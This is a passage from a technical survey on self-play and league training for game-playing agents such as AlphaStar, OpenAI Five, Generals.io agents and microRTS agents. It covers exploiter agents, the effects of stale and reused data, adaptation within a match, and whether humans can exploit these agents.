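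Adding main exploiters raised the rating further, from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The same additions raised a measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation from 6% to 35% and then 62%. The rating gains may partly reflect the choice of test opponents, which included 20 league exploiters from the full training run and so could favour agents that had trained against similar ones. A league with exploiters also takes more computation because it trains more agents.

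The full league contained around 3 million cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time, but only around 200 of them consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents seem to have improved without cycling through the same strategies.

In anonymous games on the official online ladder, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of players with all three races, but the final test added only 30 games per race.

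### Cheaper leagues

AlphaStar's twelve agents each used 32 specialised processors for 44 days, or about 17,000 processor-days in total. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports on a similar league that researchers trained with less hardware. Giving the exploiters as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per round, so new players would have joined the league too rarely. With fewer steps, the exploiters fell further behind the main agent as training went on. The researchers then designed a new kind of exploiter that keeps adding opponents of comparable strength.

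*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang et al., 2023) introduces ROA-Star, an agent trained with two changes to AlphaStar's league. Its exploiters each pursue a specific goal, which makes them better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters. The agents in the league also learn to model their opponent, so they respond better to its strategy during the match. Huang and colleagues report that ROA-Star was stronger than AlphaStar, with orders of magnitude less computation. This comparison covers both changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from opponent modelling.

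### OpenAI Five and the age of data

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a real-time game between two teams of five characters. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a version limited to 17 of the game's 117 characters. It learned with PPO, without imitating human games, but Berner and colleagues gave it a hand-designed reward for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources.

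The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, to keep it from forgetting how to beat a variety of opponents. Each of the N past versions had a score q_i, and the system chose version i with a probability p_i proportional to the exponential of its score. When the current agent beat version i, the score changed to

$$q_i-\frac{0.01}{N\,p_i}$$

The score fell if the current agent won and stayed the same if it lost, so a version that the agent beat easily appeared less and less often. Dividing by p_i compensated for the agent meeting some versions rarely, so the average rate at which a version's score fell depended only on how often the agent beat it. Old versions soon dropped out of use when the agent improved quickly, and the agent faced a wider range of them when progress slowed.

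In an early design, actors played complete games before sending them to the learner. By then the data could be several hours old and thousands of updates behind, and learning from it was often useless or harmful. In the final system, the actors sent data after about 30 seconds of play, fetched new weights about once a minute and continued the same game.

Berner and colleagues then measured how older data affected learning in smaller training runs. The learner published a new version of the network every 32 gradient steps, and they defined the age of a sample as the number of versions published since the actor played it. Making the data about eight versions older slowed learning significantly, even though eight versions took only a few minutes to produce in a project that lasted months.

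Reusing data also hurt training. When the learner used each sample two or three times on average, training took about twice as long to reach the same skill. When it used each sample about six times, the agent stopped improving at a very low level. By contrast, PPO makes 3 passes over its data on Atari and 10 on simulated robots, and DQN uses each transition 32 times.

In the reuse experiment, the researchers increased reuse by reducing the number of actors, so the learner also trained on fewer different games. Some of the slowdown may come from this less varied data. Each setting had only one run, and all the runs covered early training.

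The age experiment can't separate the effects of policy lag and opponent change either. In self-play, a sample that is eight versions old comes from an old copy of the learner, usually playing against an equally old copy. PPO's importance weight partly corrects for the policy lag but not for the change in opponent. Repeating the test against a frozen opponent could have separated the two effects.

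A test version that waited for new data, using only on-policy samples and each at most once, learned about as much per update as the normal system. But it took nearly three times as long to reach the same skill because its machines spent so much time waiting. Using slightly old data was therefore better, as long as the data were no more than about one version old.

### Generals.io with and without past opponents

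In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells and try to capture each other's base. Fog hides most of the map, but a scoreboard shows the size of each player's land and army. The two leading agents for this game came out only a year apart and used quite different training methods.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained an agent to imitate highly rated players, using 16,320 of their games. They then trained it with PPO against its three most recent saved versions. When a new version won 45% of its games against this pool, it replaced the oldest member. The opponents always played their most likely move, because agents that trained against randomised opponents learned to exploit the resulting mistakes instead of playing soundly.

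After 36 hours of training on one graphics processor, the agent ranked among the top 25 human players. It also won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the best earlier program. The table shows the effect of adding each part of the training in turn, measured over 2,000 games per pair.

| Training | Win rate against imitation alone | Win rate against the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and self-play | 68.8% | – |
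| With rewards for land, army and castles | 73.6% | 71.9% |
| With a pool of past versions | 73.6% | 70.2% |

Ordinary self-play produced an overly aggressive agent that experienced players could fend off. The extra rewards made it more careful. The agent trained against a pool of opponents beat the previous agent in 70% of games but did no better against the imitation agent than its predecessor had, so beating the previous version doesn't guarantee better results against other opponents.

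The 2026 agent by Straka and colleagues learned with PPO by playing only against its current self, with no human games and a reward only for winning or losing. The researchers first placed the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart so that the agent could win by accident, then gradually increased the distance to at least 17. The entropy coefficient started at 0.05, the default that Rudolph and colleagues used, and fell to about 0.006.

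This agent ranked first in the public rankings for ten weeks in a row. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent, losing the other because of a connection failure.

Its training was also on-policy, apart from the small drift within each PPO update. The game simulator and the network ran together on graphics processors, and the learner went through each new batch once before playing again. The simulator can reach over 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor, compared with about 3,500 for the 2025 version on a 12-core computer. The final agent trained on roughly 40 billion turns, which would have taken the older simulator more than four months to play, even without any learning. Fast simulation therefore removes the main reason to accept policy lag, but it is harder to achieve with commercial games such as StarCraft II.

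The result shows that a strong agent for a real-time strategy game doesn't need a league. A pool might still have helped, since Straka and colleagues didn't test one in the new system. They suggest that their running average of the network's weights preserves some skill against opponents that the latest version no longer meets. But the average covers only about the last 1,000 of 38,000 rounds of training, and they tested it against the latest version, not against old opponents.

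Extra rewards mattered less with longer training. In a smaller experiment, they gave an advantage of about 150 Elo points after 24 hours and 90 after 48 hours. Ordinary self-play may therefore have been weak in 2025 partly because of too little training.

### Scripted opponents in microRTS

MicroRTS is a simplified strategy game for research. Researchers often train agents for it against scripted programs, whose strategies differ from each other but don't change. The PPO agent in *Gym-μRTS* (2021) trained against a range of these programs for 63 hours and won 91% of its games against a pool of them.

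The winner of the 2023 microRTS competition, RAISocketAI, also builds on PPO. According to *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), its designer fine-tuned it repeatedly and adapted it to particular maps. The paper's own method combines a bandit algorithm with a policy that takes commands. The bandit algorithm tries different strategies and increasingly picks the ones that yield the highest rewards. This resembles the libraries of responses described earlier, except that one network can carry out all the strategies.

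### Do these agents adapt during a match?

An agent with fixed weights can still respond to an opponent's strategy if it can observe that strategy. Suppose an opponent attacks early in 20% of matches and builds up its economy in the rest. A defensive plan wins 70% of matches against the early attack and 40% against the economic build-up. An economic plan wins 20% against the early attack and 60% against the build-up.

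Without scouting, the agent does better with the economic plan, which wins 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52% of matches. If it can scout and choose the right plan each time, it wins 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 60% = 62%, assuming that scouting doesn't weaken either plan. If the opponent switches to attacking early in every match, the agent that scouts wins 70% without new training, while the one that always follows the economic plan wins 20%.

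Memory lets the agent use what it has scouted after the fog of war hides it again. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had recurrent networks that carried information from one moment to the next. The 2026 Generals.io agent instead receives a record of what it has seen, such as the last known size of each enemy army. It also gets the last 512 values of the opponent's land and army totals, which can reveal whether a hidden opponent is expanding or preparing an attack.

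Straka and colleagues looked for signs that this agent works out where the enemy base is. They divided the map into 64 patches and found one part of the network whose attention tended to settle on the patch containing the base. After the two sides had met but before the base was visible, that part's attention peaked on the correct patch in 32% of turns and within one patch of it in 79%. Random guessing would achieve 1.6% and 12%.

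In one game, the attention narrowed to a single area even though the agent had seen nothing new of the opponent, possibly because an opponent based nearby would have attacked by then. This suggests that the network infers a hidden fact about the current match, but the researchers didn't test whether its moves depend on this inference.

An agent can see its opponent's strategy and still lose if it never learned how to respond. *Gym-μRTS* gives an example with Droplet, a program that often attacks early with its workers and destroys the agent's first barracks, which other opponents rarely do. The agent keeps trying to build another barracks until it runs out of resources, and then loses. Both players see the full state of the game here, as *CausalXRL* (2026) explains, so the agent doesn't lose for lack of information.

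Straka and Schmid saw the 2025 Generals.io agent fail in a similar way, though in very few games. In one game, it kept capturing castles while the opponent was attacking it. They describe this as getting stuck in a single mode of play.

An agent could learn a new response by changing its weights, but a single match provides little data for this. Vinyals and colleagues tested fixed snapshots of AlphaStar, and Straka and colleagues used the same network for their whole two-month test. The Generals.io agent's memory also resets after each game, so a person who finds a weakness can try to exploit it again in the next one.

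### Can people find a weakness and reuse it?

AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder didn't know who they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure how exploitable the agent is under repeated play. In December 2018, a preliminary version had won all ten games against two professionals. One of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then beat a prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do. This was a single game against a different version, so it is weak evidence of a repeatable weakness.

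There is indirect evidence that the league made AlphaStar harder to exploit. The league's main exploiters, which were trained only to beat the main agents, became less successful as training went on. But they had limited time to find a weakness before they restarted, while human players can study an opponent for months.

In an open test over four days in April 2019, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of them. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and without those games its win rate would be 99.0%.

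Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five a total of 42 times, so 13 of its losses were to teams that had already beaten it. Some teams may have found a weakness they could reuse, or the best teams may simply have won more than once. Berner and colleagues don't report how many games those teams played, so we can't tell from these totals which explanation is right.

The 2026 Generals.io agent has the longest record of games against the same human players. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, won 67 of 256 games against it. Shimatetsu, one of the two highest-rated human players, won 18 of 50.

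Neither player seems to have found a reliable way to beat the agent. It won 72% of its games against the two of them combined in the two-month test, and 12 of 15 in the following months with the same network. But these were ordinary ranked games, and the players may not have been looking for a weakness. A stricter test would freeze the agent and train a challenger against it, as researchers did in Goofspiel and Footsies.
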